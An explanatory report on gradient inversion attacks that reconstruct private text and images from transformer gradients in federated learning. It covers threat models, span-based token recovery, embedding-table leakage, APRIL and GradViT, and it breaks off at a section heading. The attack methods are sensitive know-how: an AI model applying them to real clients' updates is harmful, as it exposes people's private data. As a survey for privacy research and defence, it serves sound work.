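# Gradient inversion against transformer models: can private text or images be recovered from large-model gradients?

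## What is gradient inversion, and who is in a position to try it?

Gradient inversion reconstructs training data from the gradients, or weight updates, computed on that data. It matters mostly in federated learning, where participants (clients) train a model together by keeping their data and sending only model updates to a server that combines them. Hospitals have used federated learning to build medical models together, and phone keyboard developers have used it to improve next-word prediction. It protects privacy only if nobody can reconstruct the text or images from the updates. This report focuses on transformers, the architecture behind large language models and many image models.

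### A gradient with one weight

Take a model with a single weight, w, which predicts y by multiplying x by w. Let w be 2, and let the only training example be x = 3, y = 12. The model predicts 6, which is too low by 6. If the squared difference measures the error (the "loss"), the loss is 36. The gradient is the derivative of that loss with respect to w:

$$2(wx - y)x = 2 \times (6 - 12) \times 3 = -36$$

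The minus sign means that raising w lowers the loss. Training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weight. With a multiplier (the learning rate) of 0.01, w moves from 2 to 2.36 and the prediction rises to 7.08.

Suppose an outsider knows that w was 2 and sees the number −36. The outsider can't identify the example from that alone, since x = 1, y = 20 also produces −36. But if the outsider also knows that y was 12, the equation has exactly one solution, x = 3.

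Real models give an observer far more equations. The smallest image transformer introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) has 86 million weights, so one image yields 86 million gradient entries, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds only about 150,000 numbers. Having more equations than unknowns doesn't prove that the image can be recovered, because many of the equations are redundant, but it makes recovery more plausible than it first sounds. The algebra of particular layers makes it more plausible still.

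Training normally averages the gradient over a batch of B examples. If the batch includes a second example, x = 1 and y = 4, whose gradient at w = 2 is −4, the observer sees only the average of the two gradients, −20. Much of the difficulty of gradient inversion comes from undoing this averaging.

### One round of federated learning

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named federated learning and introduced its two standard forms. In both, the server starts each round by picking some of the clients and sending them the current weights.

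Under FedSGD, each client computes one gradient on its own data and sends it to the server. The server averages the gradients, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and takes one training step. Under FedAvg, each client takes several training steps locally and returns the resulting weights, which the server averages. FedAvg was designed to reduce communication, which is the main constraint when the clients are phones.

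This difference affects how hard the attack is. In the one-weight example, a FedAvg client that takes a second step on the same data computes a new gradient of −29.52 at w = 2.36 and finishes at about 2.655. A server that knows the learning rate can calculate that the two gradients sum to −65.52, but it can't determine either one from that sum, and it never received the weight at which the client computed the second. Real clients take many more steps. For example, 20 passes over 600 examples in batches of 50 take 240 steps. *SoK* (2024), a systematic review of gradient leakage, criticizes attack papers for often assuming that a client puts all its private data into one batch and takes a single step. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also treats FedAvg as significantly harder to attack than FedSGD. So the first thing to check about any reported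 recovery is whether the experiment used FedSGD or FedAvg.

### What a transformer does with its input

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, designed for translation. The model first splits text into tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed vocabulary (about 37,000 in the paper's English–German model). A table inside the model assigns each token an embedding, a vector of d numbers. The hidden dimension d is the same in every layer and was 512 in the original base model. The model adds a second vector to each embedding to mark the token's position, because its other operations don't account for token order.

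Stack these vectors as rows and the result is a matrix Z, with one row per token and d columns. An attention layer multiplies Z by three weight matrices to get queries, keys and values:

$$Q = ZW^Q, \qquad K = ZW^K, \qquad V = ZW^V$$

The layer compares each token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and outputs the values mixed in those proportions. This adds information from the other tokens to each token's vector. A small network then processes each position separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure.

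At the bottom of the model, Z depends only on which token is at which position, and this matters for the attacks. The embedding table is part of the model, so the server already has it and can compute the embedding of any token it guesses. *DAGER* (2024), an attack on language models, relies on this.

The second is which tokens each position can draw on. In an encoder such as BERT, the vector at each position depends on the whole sequence. In a decoder such as GPT-2 or Llama, a mask blocks later positions, so the vector at position five depends only on the first five tokens. An attacker can therefore test guesses about a decoder's input from left to right, one token at a time. This doesn't work on an encoder, because a wrong guess anywhere in the sentence changes the vectors at every position.

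Vision transformers apply the same architecture to images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. An image of height H and width W yields HW/P² patches that are P pixels on a side, so a 224-by-224 image in 16-pixel patches becomes 196 tokens. A learned matrix maps each patch's 768 colour values to an embedding, and the model adds position vectors as before. They built three sizes of the model, all encoders, with hidden dimensions of 768, 1,024 and 1,280. An attacker can try every possible word piece in turn because there are only some tens of thousands, but can't do the same for patches because a patch can hold practically any pattern of colours.

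### How Deep Leakage from Gradients changed the picture

Before 2019, researchers already knew that updates could leak some information. McMahan and colleagues argued that an update generally carries much less information than the raw data, but noted that with a simple word-count model, the non-zero gradient entries reveal exactly which words the user typed. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) showed that the embedding table of a neural network leaks in the same way, because only the rows for words in the batch change. They could also tell whether a certain person appeared in a batch of photographs. These leaks were already bad for privacy, but they exposed properties of the data and unordered lists of words, and nobody had yet recovered the photographs or sentences themselves.

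Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, went after the data itself. They described a long-standing belief that gradients are safe to share, and then recovered images almost pixel for pixel and sentences nearly word for word. The method is short:

1. Fill a dummy input and a dummy label with random numbers.
2. Run them through the model and compute the gradient they produce.
3. Measure how far this dummy gradient lies from the real one.
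4. Adjust the dummy input and label, leaving the model's weights alone, so that the distance shrinks. Repeat from step 2.

This is ordinary training turned inside out, with the weights fixed and the data moving. Researchers call it gradient matching, and most later attacks on images solve some version of the same problem:

$$\hat{x}, \hat{y} = \arg\min_{x,\,y} \; D\big(\nabla_W \mathcal{L}(f_W(x), y),\; g\big) + \lambda R(x)$$

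The attacker knows the model f_W and its weights W. The loss 𝓛 compares the model's output for an input x with a label y, and ∇_W is the gradient with respect to the weights. The first term inside D is the gradient computed from the attacker's guess, g is the gradient the attacker observed, and D measures the distance between them. "Arg min" means the x and y that minimize the whole expression, and the hats mark these as the attacker's reconstruction. R(x) penalizes inputs that look unlike real images or sentences, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. This penalty is one way to add a prior (outside knowledge of what real data look like).

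Zhu and colleagues used the squared Euclidean distance for D and no penalty. Words can't be changed gradually, so for text they adjusted the embeddings and then replaced each one with the nearest entry in the embedding table.

Their evidence was narrower than their main claim. The image experiments used a convolutional network, an older design that scans a picture with small filters, and they had modified it to make the optimisation smoother. The only transformer they tested was BERT, on three sentences from a conference web page, which became readable within about 30 steps. All the models had random weights, as at the start of training. The image attack worked for batches of up to 8 and pictures of up to 64 by 64 pixels.

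*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) recovered high-resolution images, even from trained networks, by matching the gradient's direction and ignoring its length. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) showed that this attack assumed the attacker knew the labels of the private images, and also the averages and variances that certain layers had computed on the private batch. Federated learning requires clients to share neither. Without the layer statistics, the attack on a single high-resolution photograph no longer gave a recognisable picture. A striking reconstruction can therefore depend on information that a real attacker might lack.

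### Who could attempt it

An attacker needs the model's weights and an update computed from someone else's data. Ordinary users of a finished chatbot can't try the attack because they never see a gradient. Researchers distinguish three kinds of attacker in federated training.

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but studies what it receives. It has the weights it sent out, the architecture, the vocabulary and the embedding table, and it receives each client's update separately, round after round. An eavesdropper on the connection between a client and the server sees much the same information, and Gupta, Gao and colleagues (2022) designed their attack in *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* for such an eavesdropper. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of clients' updates. This considerably limits what the server sees,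 but Huang and colleagues point out that it can still try to invert the sum.

An honest-but-curious client sees less than the server. Each round, it receives the new global model and can subtract the previous model and its own contribution to get the combined update of all the other participants, as Melis and colleagues describe. If only two participants share gradients, this is the other participant's exact gradient. In a group of thirty, the client gets twenty-nine updates combined, and even a successful reconstruction may not reveal whose data it has found. Two hospitals training a model together are therefore much more exposed to each other than two phones among thousands.

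A malicious server sees the same kind of updates as the curious server, but it breaks the rules by first altering the weights or architecture it sends out so that those updates reveal more. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024), a survey organised by type of attacker, describes servers that plant extra components in the model or send different clients inconsistent versions of it, often to isolate one example's gradient from a large batch. Such attacks can defeat secure aggregation, but they leave traces in the model that a careful client could look for. A curious server leaves no such traces because it only reads the updates it receives.

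These three are not the only possible attackers. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) describes a client that manipulates its own updates to expose its peers' data. But most of the evidence on transformers concerns the honest-but-curious server, and a malicious server's success is weak evidence of what an honest-but-curious one could do.

### How to read the scores

Papers on images usually report three numbers, each comparing the reconstruction with the private original.

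PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is computed from the mean squared error (MSE) between corresponding pixels. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, it equals 10 log₁₀(1/MSE) decibels, and higher means closer. Each additional 10 decibels means a tenfold smaller MSE. Zhu and colleagues reported errors below 0.03, or a PSNR above about 15; an error of 0.001 would give 30. SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small neighbourhoods of the two images. It reaches 1 when they are identical, and higher is again better for the attacker. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures how far apart the two images' internal representations are in a neural network trained on vision tasks. Despite its name, it is a distance, so lower means closer.

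Shi and colleagues warn that pixel-based measures of reconstruction quality can miss real leakage, because a noisy or distorted face may score badly and still identify its owner. Leakage can also be overestimated. Guo and colleagues found that some attacks which search through the outputs of a pre-trained image generator produce sharp pictures that resemble the private image in content but are not that image. If the private image is a client's photograph of their dog, a clear picture of a similar dog is a much smaller breach than recovering the photograph itself.

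Text recovery is usually measured with ROUGE, which counts overlap with the original. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. Both run from 0 to 1, though some papers multiply by 100. An example from Gupta and colleagues shows why both are needed. At an intermediate stage, their attack turns "The cat chases the mouse" into "The mouse chases the cat", which reverses the meaning. ROUGE-1 is still a perfect 1 because all five words are there, but ROUGE-2 is 0.75 because only three of the four word pairs survive. Exact sentence recovery is the strictest measure and the easiest to interpret. It is the share of sentences that the attacker reproduces token for token.

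It also matters whether a score covers one sentence or the whole batch. Gupta and colleagues count an attack as successful if it recovers one sentence from a batch, reasoning that one leaked sentence already breaks the privacy promise. Shi and colleagues describe a similar convention for images. This standard is sensible for deciding whether a system is private, but estimating how much of the data an attacker would recover requires an average over the whole batch.

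### Extracting memorised text is a different attack

Trained language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and this is easily confused with gradient inversion. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the standard test for such reproduction. The tester gives the model the opening of a training passage, commonly 50 tokens, and checks whether it continues with the next 50. This works only on passages the model has memorized, which are a portion of the training data.

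Gradient inversion works from the update itself, so the model need not have memorised anything. In principle, any example in any batch is at risk from the first round, including text the finished model could never repeat. But the attacker has to be inside the training process or listening in on it. One partial exception to the independence from memorisation is the attack by Gupta and colleagues, which uses the language model under training to guess plausible sentences and so works better when that model has begun to memorise the client's text.

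The two attacks also differ in how one tells a true recovery from a lucky guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a model can produce, word for word, text that it never trained on, so a verbatim match is weak evidence until one compares it with similar text from outside the training set. Someone inverting a gradient can check more directly, by computing the gradient of the reconstruction and comparing it with the observed one. This check is less reliable when different inputs produce similar gradients, and Guo and colleagues found that different images produce more similar gradients once a model is well trained.

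## Why does a transformer's gradient contain its input?

Gradient matching searches for an input by trial and correction. An attacker can often skip much of that search by using linear algebra to extract the input from the gradients of a transformer's first layers. These gradients contain the input because a transformer begins by multiplying its token vectors by weight matrices, and the gradient of each weight depends on the values it multiplied.

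### One input

A linear layer computes Y = XW + b, where each row of X is one input, W is the weight matrix, and b is the bias, a vector that the layer adds to every row of XW. Suppose there is only one input, x. Let e, the output error, be the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Each entry of e measures how steeply the loss rises as the corresponding output number rises.

Raising the weight in row p and column q by a tiny amount raises output number q by x_p times that amount, so the loss changes at the rate x_p e_q. Raising bias number q raises output number q one for one, so the loss changes at the rate e_q. In matrix form:

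$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = x^\top e, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = e$$

Each column of a linear layer's weight gradient is the input x multiplied by one entry of the error e, and the bias gradient is e itself. If x = (1, 0, 2) and e = (1, 2), the weight gradient has the rows (1, 2), (0, 0) and (2, 4), and the bias gradient is (1, 2). Dividing the first column, (1, 0, 2), by 1 or the second, (2, 0, 4), by 2 gives x. This works for any column whose error isn't zero. Phong and colleagues described this attack in 2018 for very shallow networks. If the layer has no bias, the attacker still learns x up to an unknown multiplier.

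When the batch holds a single image, this badly exposes a network that takes in the whole image as one long vector. A transformer is less exposed because it has one vector per token, so even a single sentence gives the layer many inputs at once.

### Many tokens

Let X hold n tokens, one per row, and let E be the matrix of their output errors, also one row per token. Each token contributes its own product, and the contributions add up:

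$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^\top e_i = X^\top E$$

*SPEAR* (2024), an attack on fully connected networks, builds on this factorisation. The first consequence is a limit on the gradient's rank, the number of linearly independent columns. Every column of XᵀE is a linear combination of the n token vectors, so the rank is at most n, however large W is. Kariyappa and colleagues had noticed this low rank earlier. *DAGER* applies the result to a transformer's query, key and value matrices, where n counts all the tokens in the batch. In the smallest GPT-2 model these matrices have 768 rows, but the gradient columns from a single 20-token sentence span at most 20 dimensions.

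The second consequence is the one that attackers use. The span of a set of vectors is everything that linear combinations of them can reach. The columns of XᵀE are combinations of the token vectors, so their span lies inside the span of the token vectors. If E also has rank n, meaning that no token's error row is a combination of the other rows, then multiplying by E loses no directions and the two spans have the same dimension. One contains the other, so they must be identical:

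$$\text{colspan}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}\right) = \text{span}(x_1, \dots, x_n) \qquad \text{if } n < d \text{ and } \text{rank}(E) = n$$

The attacker doesn't need to know E. The attention scores, later layers, labels and loss function all affect E, but they don't change the span as long as E has full rank. Averaging over a batch doesn't change the span either, because it only divides the errors by B. The result holds for both trained and untrained models.

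The rank condition can fail for individual tokens. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar et al., 2026) gives the example of the last token in a sentence when a model trains on next-token prediction. The model predicts that token but never uses it to predict another, so its error row is zero and its embedding drops out of the sum. An attacker can then recover the sentence except for its last token. For other tokens the condition is mild, because it mostly requires that the loss depend on each of them.

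The condition n < d matters more, because once there are as many tokens as dimensions, the columns generally span the entire space, so every possible vector lies in their span. With d = 768, 38 sentences of 20 tokens each total 760 tokens, just under this hidden-dimension limit.

### A worked example

Take two tokens with the embeddings (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and suppose their output errors are (1, 2) and (3, −1). The layer has three inputs and, to keep the numbers few, only two outputs. The gradient is:

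$$X^\top E = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & -1 \\ 5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker sees only the matrix on the right. Its columns are (1, 3, 5) and (2, −1, 3). In both, the third number is twice the first plus the second, so the columns span the plane z = 2x + y, where x, y and z are now the coordinates.

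The attacker can test any embedding from the model's table against this plane. The embedding (1, 0, 2) passes, since 2 × 1 + 0 = 2. So does (0, 1, 1), since 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. A wrong candidate such as (1, 1, 0) would need a third coordinate of 3 and has 0. Its distance from the plane is

$$\frac{|2 \times 1 + 1 - 0|}{\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2 + 1^2}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 1.22$$

This is the span check, and *DAGER* turns it into a full attack on text by applying it to every token in the vocabulary. Because computers round numbers, the attack has to accept small distances from the plane as well as zero. In exact arithmetic, a random vector has zero probability of landing on the plane, but real embeddings aren't random and the attack also accepts vectors near the plane, so false matches become more likely as n approaches d.

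### What the span leaves open

The plane contains infinitely many points besides the two embeddings. The sum of the embeddings, (1, 1, 3), lies on it too, and so does every other mixture. For any invertible n × n matrix M, the gradient factors equally well as

$$X^\top E = (X^\top M)(M^{-1} E)$$

so the gradient of W alone can't show which factorisation is the real one. The attacker needs some further fact to undo the mixing.

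In text, that fact is the vocabulary, because a mixture like (1, 1, 3) will almost never be the embedding of a real token.

*SPEAR* gets its extra fact from the ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. When a ReLU follows the layer, about half the entries of the true E are zero at the start of training, while a wrong mixture has far fewer zeros. The attack samples many candidate directions and keeps the ones that produce the most zeros. It recovered batches of up to about 25 ImageNet photographs exactly from fully connected networks, in around a minute per batch, but the computation required grows exponentially with batch size. The method doesn't work on attention layers, because no ReLU follows the query, key and value matrices.

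The bias gradient also helps, but less. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) extends the division trick to several inputs. In the worked example, the bias gradient is the sum of the error rows, (4, 1). Dividing the first column by 4 gives (0.25, 0.75, 1.25), which is a quarter of the first embedding plus three quarters of the second. Dividing the second column by 1 gives twice the first embedding minus the second. The multipliers always add up to one, so both results lie on the line through the two embeddings. This narrows the plane to a line and rules out (1, 1, 3). Bouros and Liavas added this constraint to gradient matching on images and got substantially better reconstructions in some settings. The constraint removes only one dimension however many inputs there are, so it can't separate a large batch by itself.

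Without added noise, an attacker can usually infer the batch size from the rank of a fully connected layer's gradient. For the same reason, the rank of an attention gradient shows roughly how many different token vectors went into it.

### The embedding table gives away the vocabulary of a text

In a language model the table of embeddings is itself a set of trainable weights, and its gradient leaks by the much simpler route that Melis and colleagues found in older networks. The gradient of the row for token v is a sum over the positions where v occurs, so it is exactly zero if v isn't in the batch:

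$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial T_v} = \sum_{i \,:\, s_i = v} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

Here T_v is the row for v, s_i is the token at position i, and z_i is the embedding at that position. An attacker who lists the non-zero rows gets the text's bag of words (the words without their order). This needs no optimisation. The hidden-dimension limit doesn't apply either, because a longer text produces more non-zero rows.

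This works cleanly only if the model has a separate table for its output. To predict the next token, a language model compares its final vector h with one output row for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. If p_v is the probability the model gives to token v, the gradient of that token's output row at one position is (p_v − 1)h when v really came next and p_v h when it didn't. Every token gets some probability, so practically every output row gets a nonzero gradient. Many models save memory by using the same table for input and output, which is called tying. In a tied model, the attacker sees only the sum of the input and output gradients, which has practically no zero rows to show which tokens were absent from the input.

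Tying weakens the signal but doesn't remove it. The factor p_v − 1 for a token that did come next is usually much larger in magnitude than the p_v of a token that didn't, so the rows with the largest gradients still tend to belong to words in the text. Shrikanth and colleagues measured the difference tying makes on movie reviews. In Pythia-160M, which has separate input and output tables, they identified 866 of 921 distinct tokens with no false positives. The update combined 128 sentences from four clients and held up to 2,048 tokens, well over the model's hidden dimension of 768. Most of the 55 missing tokens probably appeared only at the end of a sentence, where a token gets no input gradient.

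In GPT-2, which uses the same table for input and output embeddings, the 4,096 rows with the largest gradients included 875 of the 906 tokens in the text, but about four in five of these candidates were wrong. This list is much worse, though it still cuts a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens by a factor of twelve before the attacker does anything else.

Gemma and the smallest Llama 3.2 model also tie their tables. Shrikanth and colleagues note that tying is standard in small models for users' devices, and these are the models that clients are most likely to train themselves. Tying blurs the gradient only when the model is trained to predict words. If a client fine-tunes a tied model to classify documents, with a new classification layer replacing word prediction, the table receives no output gradients and the zeros return. A client could prevent this leak by freezing the embedding table, but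 the attention gradients would still reveal the span.

### APRIL: solving for an image directly

An image transformer has no word table for an attacker to read and no vocabulary to test against the span. But if the attacker knew the error matrix E, the gradient XᵀE would give a system of linear equations for X. *APRIL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that a common design choice can reveal something equally useful.

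Let Z be the matrix of patch vectors that enters the first attention layer, and let G be the derivative of the loss with respect to Z. The layer uses Z three times, to make queries, keys and values, so G is a sum of three terms:

$$G = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q} W^{Q\top} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial K} W^{K\top} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial V} W^{V\top}$$

The attacker has the weight matrices but not the three derivatives beside them. Multiplying both sides by Zᵀ fixes this, because Zᵀ(∂𝓛/∂Q) is exactly the gradient of W^Q, which the client sends. The same holds for the other two terms:

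$$Z^\top G = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W^Q} W^{Q\top} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W^K} W^{K\top} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W^V} W^{V\top}$$

The attacker now knows everything on the right-hand side of the equation, and the softmax inside the attention layer, which looks like the hard part to invert, no longer appears in it. If G is also known, the equation is linear in Z. With 196 patches and a hidden dimension of 768, there are 150,528 unknowns and 589,824 equations. Many of the equations are redundant, but together they still determine Z if the rows of G are independent.

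The missing quantity G comes from the position embedding. Each row of Z is a patch vector plus a position vector, so changing a position vector affects the loss exactly as much as changing the corresponding row of Z by the same amount. The gradient of the position embedding therefore equals G. When the position vectors are learnable weights, as in the original vision transformer, the client sends this gradient with the others. The attacker solves for Z, subtracts the position vectors, and reverses the linear map from pixels to patch vectors. If the position vectors are fixed, the client sends no gradient for them and this closed-form attack fails.

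The derivation works only if Z goes straight into the attention layer. A standard vision transformer normalises Z first, and a residual connection carries Z around the attention layer and adds it back. Both alter the relation between the position gradient and G. Lu and colleagues therefore ran the closed-form attack on a modified transformer with attention directly on top of the position embedding, and it produced images almost indistinguishable from the originals. When they reduced the hidden dimension from 768 in steps, the image was solidly protected only once the dimension had fallen to about half the number of patches. They doubted that such a narrow network could be accurate.

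The closed form also works for only one image at a time. With two images, the position gradient is G₁ + G₂, and the right-hand side of the equation becomes Z₁ᵀG₁ + Z₂ᵀG₂. The attacker has one equation and can't split either sum. If, for example, the two inputs are the single numbers 2 and 6 and their derivatives are 3 and −2, the products sum to −6 and the derivatives sum to 1. Solving as if there were one input then gives −6, which resembles neither. Lu and colleagues found the same with images, where the output for a batch contained almost nothing recognisable, not even an overlay of the originals.

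For standard vision transformers they fell back on gradient matching, with an extra term that rewards a guess whose position gradient points the same way as the real one. They tested this attack on 500 images from each of three datasets. It recovered handwritten digits from MNIST and tiny photographs from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, with average SSIM scores of 0.998 and 0.991. On ImageNet photographs the average was 0.099, which was higher than the 0.056 of Zhu and colleagues' attack and the 0.029 of Geiping and colleagues' attack, but still so close to zero that most of the structure was missing. Some individual reconstructions showed the colours and shapes of the original. These results support the paper's claim that position gradients make it easy to break privacy in a vision transformer much better for small images than for large ones.

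*A Unified Masked Jigsaw Puzzle Framework for Vision and Language Models* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested the analytic attack on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one from each class, as a baseline for a defence that shuffles patches. The reconstructions averaged a PSNR of 19.27 and an SSIM of 0.5203 on ViT-S, a small vision transformer, and 18.94 and 0.5182 on DeiT-S, a similar model with a different training recipe. These reconstructions are far better than the gradient-matching results on ImageNet but far worse than the near-perfect copies the theorem predicts. Both models normally have the normalisation and residual connections that break the theorem's assumptions, which may explain the shortfall.

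Another result from Ye and colleagues is hard to reconcile with APRIL's explanation. They also attacked a DeiT-S without position embeddings, and recovery was slightly better, with a PSNR of 20.22 and an SSIM of 0.5912. That model has no position gradient to exploit, so the attack as they ran it must have obtained the missing derivative some other way. Their scores are evidence that images leak from these models' gradients, but they only weakly suggest that the position embedding causes the leak.

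## How did GradViT recover images from a vision transformer?

Gradient matching alone recovers little from a vision transformer trained on ImageNet photographs, and even with APRIL's extra position term it missed most of the structure. *GradViT* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) recovered much clearer images by adding outside knowledge of what photographs look like. Its results are also the main evidence for the claim that vision transformers leak more than convolutional networks.

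### Why the earlier attack failed

GradViT, from NVIDIA, builds on GradInversion, the company's earlier attack on convolutional networks. In *See through Gradients*, Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021) used GradInversion to recover ImageNet photographs, in batches of 8 to 48, from the gradients of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

GradInversion relies heavily on batch normalisation. A batch-normalisation layer rescales each of its feature maps by that map's mean and variance over the batch, and it stores running averages of both. These averages summarise how the network responds to natural images. GradInversion adjusts its guessed images until their means and variances match the stored averages in every such layer, which steers the search away from noise that happens to fit the gradient.

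A vision transformer uses layer normalisation, which rescales each token separately and stores no averages, so an attacker has none to match. Hatamizadeh and colleagues ran GradInversion on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 86 million weights and 16-pixel patches. The recovered images had a PSNR of 10.8, compared with 12.9 on ResNet-50 and about 10 for the random noise that the attack starts from.

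The order of the patches caused more trouble. A convolutional network's filters process neighbouring pixels together, whereas in a transformer only the position embeddings mark where each patch belongs. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that gradient matching could recover plausible patches but put them in the wrong places. They attribute this to vision transformers being permutation-invariant, meaning that shuffling the patches makes no difference, but that is strictly true only of a model without position embeddings. With them, shuffling the patches changes the gradient, though perhaps not enough to guide the search.

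An experiment by Lu and colleagues supports this weaker version. When they left the position embedding's gradient (6,528 of about 7.1 million entries) out of the match, the search converged on scrambled images whose gradients closely resembled the real one. Leaving out a whole transformer layer, about 590,000 entries, didn't cause the scrambling. Much of the information about patch order seems to be in a tiny part of the gradient. Scrambling remains a problem for newer attacks. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) still got jumbled patches from vision transformers whose clients trained only small added matrices and kept the position embeddings frozen.

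### The method, term by term

GradViT starts from random noise and adjusts a whole batch of guessed images, x̂, to minimise a sum of penalties:

$$\hat{x}^* = \arg\min_{\hat{x}} \; \Gamma(t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{grad}}(\hat{x}) + \Upsilon(t)\,\mathcal{R}_{\text{image}}(\hat{x}) + \alpha_1 \mathcal{R}_{\text{patch}}(\hat{x}) + \alpha_2 \mathcal{R}_{\text{reg}}(\hat{x}) + \alpha_3 \mathcal{R}_{\text{prior}}(\hat{x})$$

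The first term measures the mismatch with the observed gradient, and the other terms form the prior. The weights Γ and Υ change with the step number t, while the three α weights stay fixed. The last term, R_prior, combines two standard penalties, one on large pixel values and one on differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation).

Before the search starts, the attacker needs the labels, because the gradient depends on them. The classification head, the model's last layer, gives them away in the same way that a language model's output rows reveal which words came next: for a single image, the features are multiplied by p − 1 for the true class and by p for every other. In ResNet-50 these features are never negative, so only the true class can have negative entries. In a batch, positive entries from other images can partly cancel the negative ones. Yin and colleagues therefore took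 the lowest entry for each class, sorted the classes by it, and kept the first B:

$$\hat{y} = \operatorname{arg\,sort}_n \left( \min_m \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{m,n}} \right)[:B]$$

Here W_{m,n} is the weight linking feature m to class n. On ImageNet validation images, this rule recovered 99.5% of labels at batch size 8 and 98.2% at batch size 64, in batches where no class appeared twice. GradViT applies the same rule to a vision transformer, whose features can be negative, so the argument from signs is no longer exact. The rule should still usually work because the true classes tend to have the largest gradients.

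With the labels fixed, GradViT computes the gradient of its guessed batch and compares it with the observed gradient layer by layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{grad}}(\hat{x}) = \sum_{l} \left\| \nabla_{W^{(l)}} \mathcal{L}(\hat{x}, \hat{y}) - \nabla_{W^{(l)}} \mathcal{L}(x^*, y^*) \right\|_2$$

Here x* and y* are the private images and labels, and the attacker already has the gradient computed from them. Zhu and colleagues squared the distance, which gives layers with large gradients even more influence.

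To replace the missing batch-normalisation statistics, GradViT uses a second network. The attacker takes a ResNet-50 that has nothing to do with the federated training, feeds the guessed images through it, and compares the mean μ and variance σ² in each layer with the averages stored there:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{image}}(\hat{x}) = \sum_{l} \left\| \mu_l(\hat{x}) - \mu_{l,\text{BN}} \right\|_2 + \sum_{l} \left\| \sigma_l^2(\hat{x}) - \sigma_{l,\text{BN}}^2 \right\|_2$$

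These averages contain nothing about the client's batch. In this respect GradViT assumes less than GradInversion did in its best runs, which used the private batch's exact statistics, though some forms of distributed training do share those. But this ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet, and the private test photographs came from there too, so the prior suited them well. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that the same network also worked as a prior for faces, which suggests that its training data needn't match the private images so closely. A server may still lack a suitable prior for, say, medical scans, and *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) excludes learned priors from its negative findings about image attacks.

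The patch-edge loss deals with the scrambling. In a real photograph, the pixels on either side of a patch border usually have similar colours. GradViT penalises the difference across every border:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{patch}}(\hat{x}) = \sum_{k=1}^{H/P - 1} \left\| \hat{x}_{\text{row } Pk} - \hat{x}_{\text{row } Pk-1} \right\|_2 + \sum_{k=1}^{W/P - 1} \left\| \hat{x}_{\text{col } Pk} - \hat{x}_{\text{col } Pk-1} \right\|_2$$

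H and W are the image's height and width, and P is the patch size. With rows numbered from zero and 16-pixel patches, the first comparison is between rows 15 and 16. A 224-by-224 image has 13 patch borders in each direction. A patch of sky in the middle of a lawn creates four hard edges, and moving it to the top of the picture removes them. The search changes pixel values gradually and can't move whole patches, but the penalty makes arrangements with smooth borders easier to reach.

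GradViT also runs the search from several random starting points (seeds) at once, an idea it takes from GradInversion. Different seeds tend to end on different versions of the same picture, with the object shifted or seen slightly differently. The method averages the candidates pixel by pixel, aligns each candidate with that average, and averages the aligned versions to get a consensus image x̂_C. It then penalises each candidate's distance from the consensus:

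$$\hat{x}_C = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} F_{s \to m}(\hat{x}_s), \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{reg}}(\hat{x}) = \left\| \hat{x} - \hat{x}_C \right\|_2$$

S is the set of seeds, and F aligns candidate s with the first, unaligned average m. Yin and colleagues used eight seeds.

All of these penalties affect the same pixels, and their timing matters. Early in the search, small changes to the pixels cause large swings in the gradient mismatch. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that applying the image prior from the start led to poor solutions. GradViT therefore leaves the image prior out for the first 60,000 of 120,000 steps, setting Υ to 0 and Γ to 0.004. It then raises Υ to 0.2 and halves Γ. By the halfway point, the images already contain most of the recognisable content, and the second half adds realism and fine detail.

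### What it recovered

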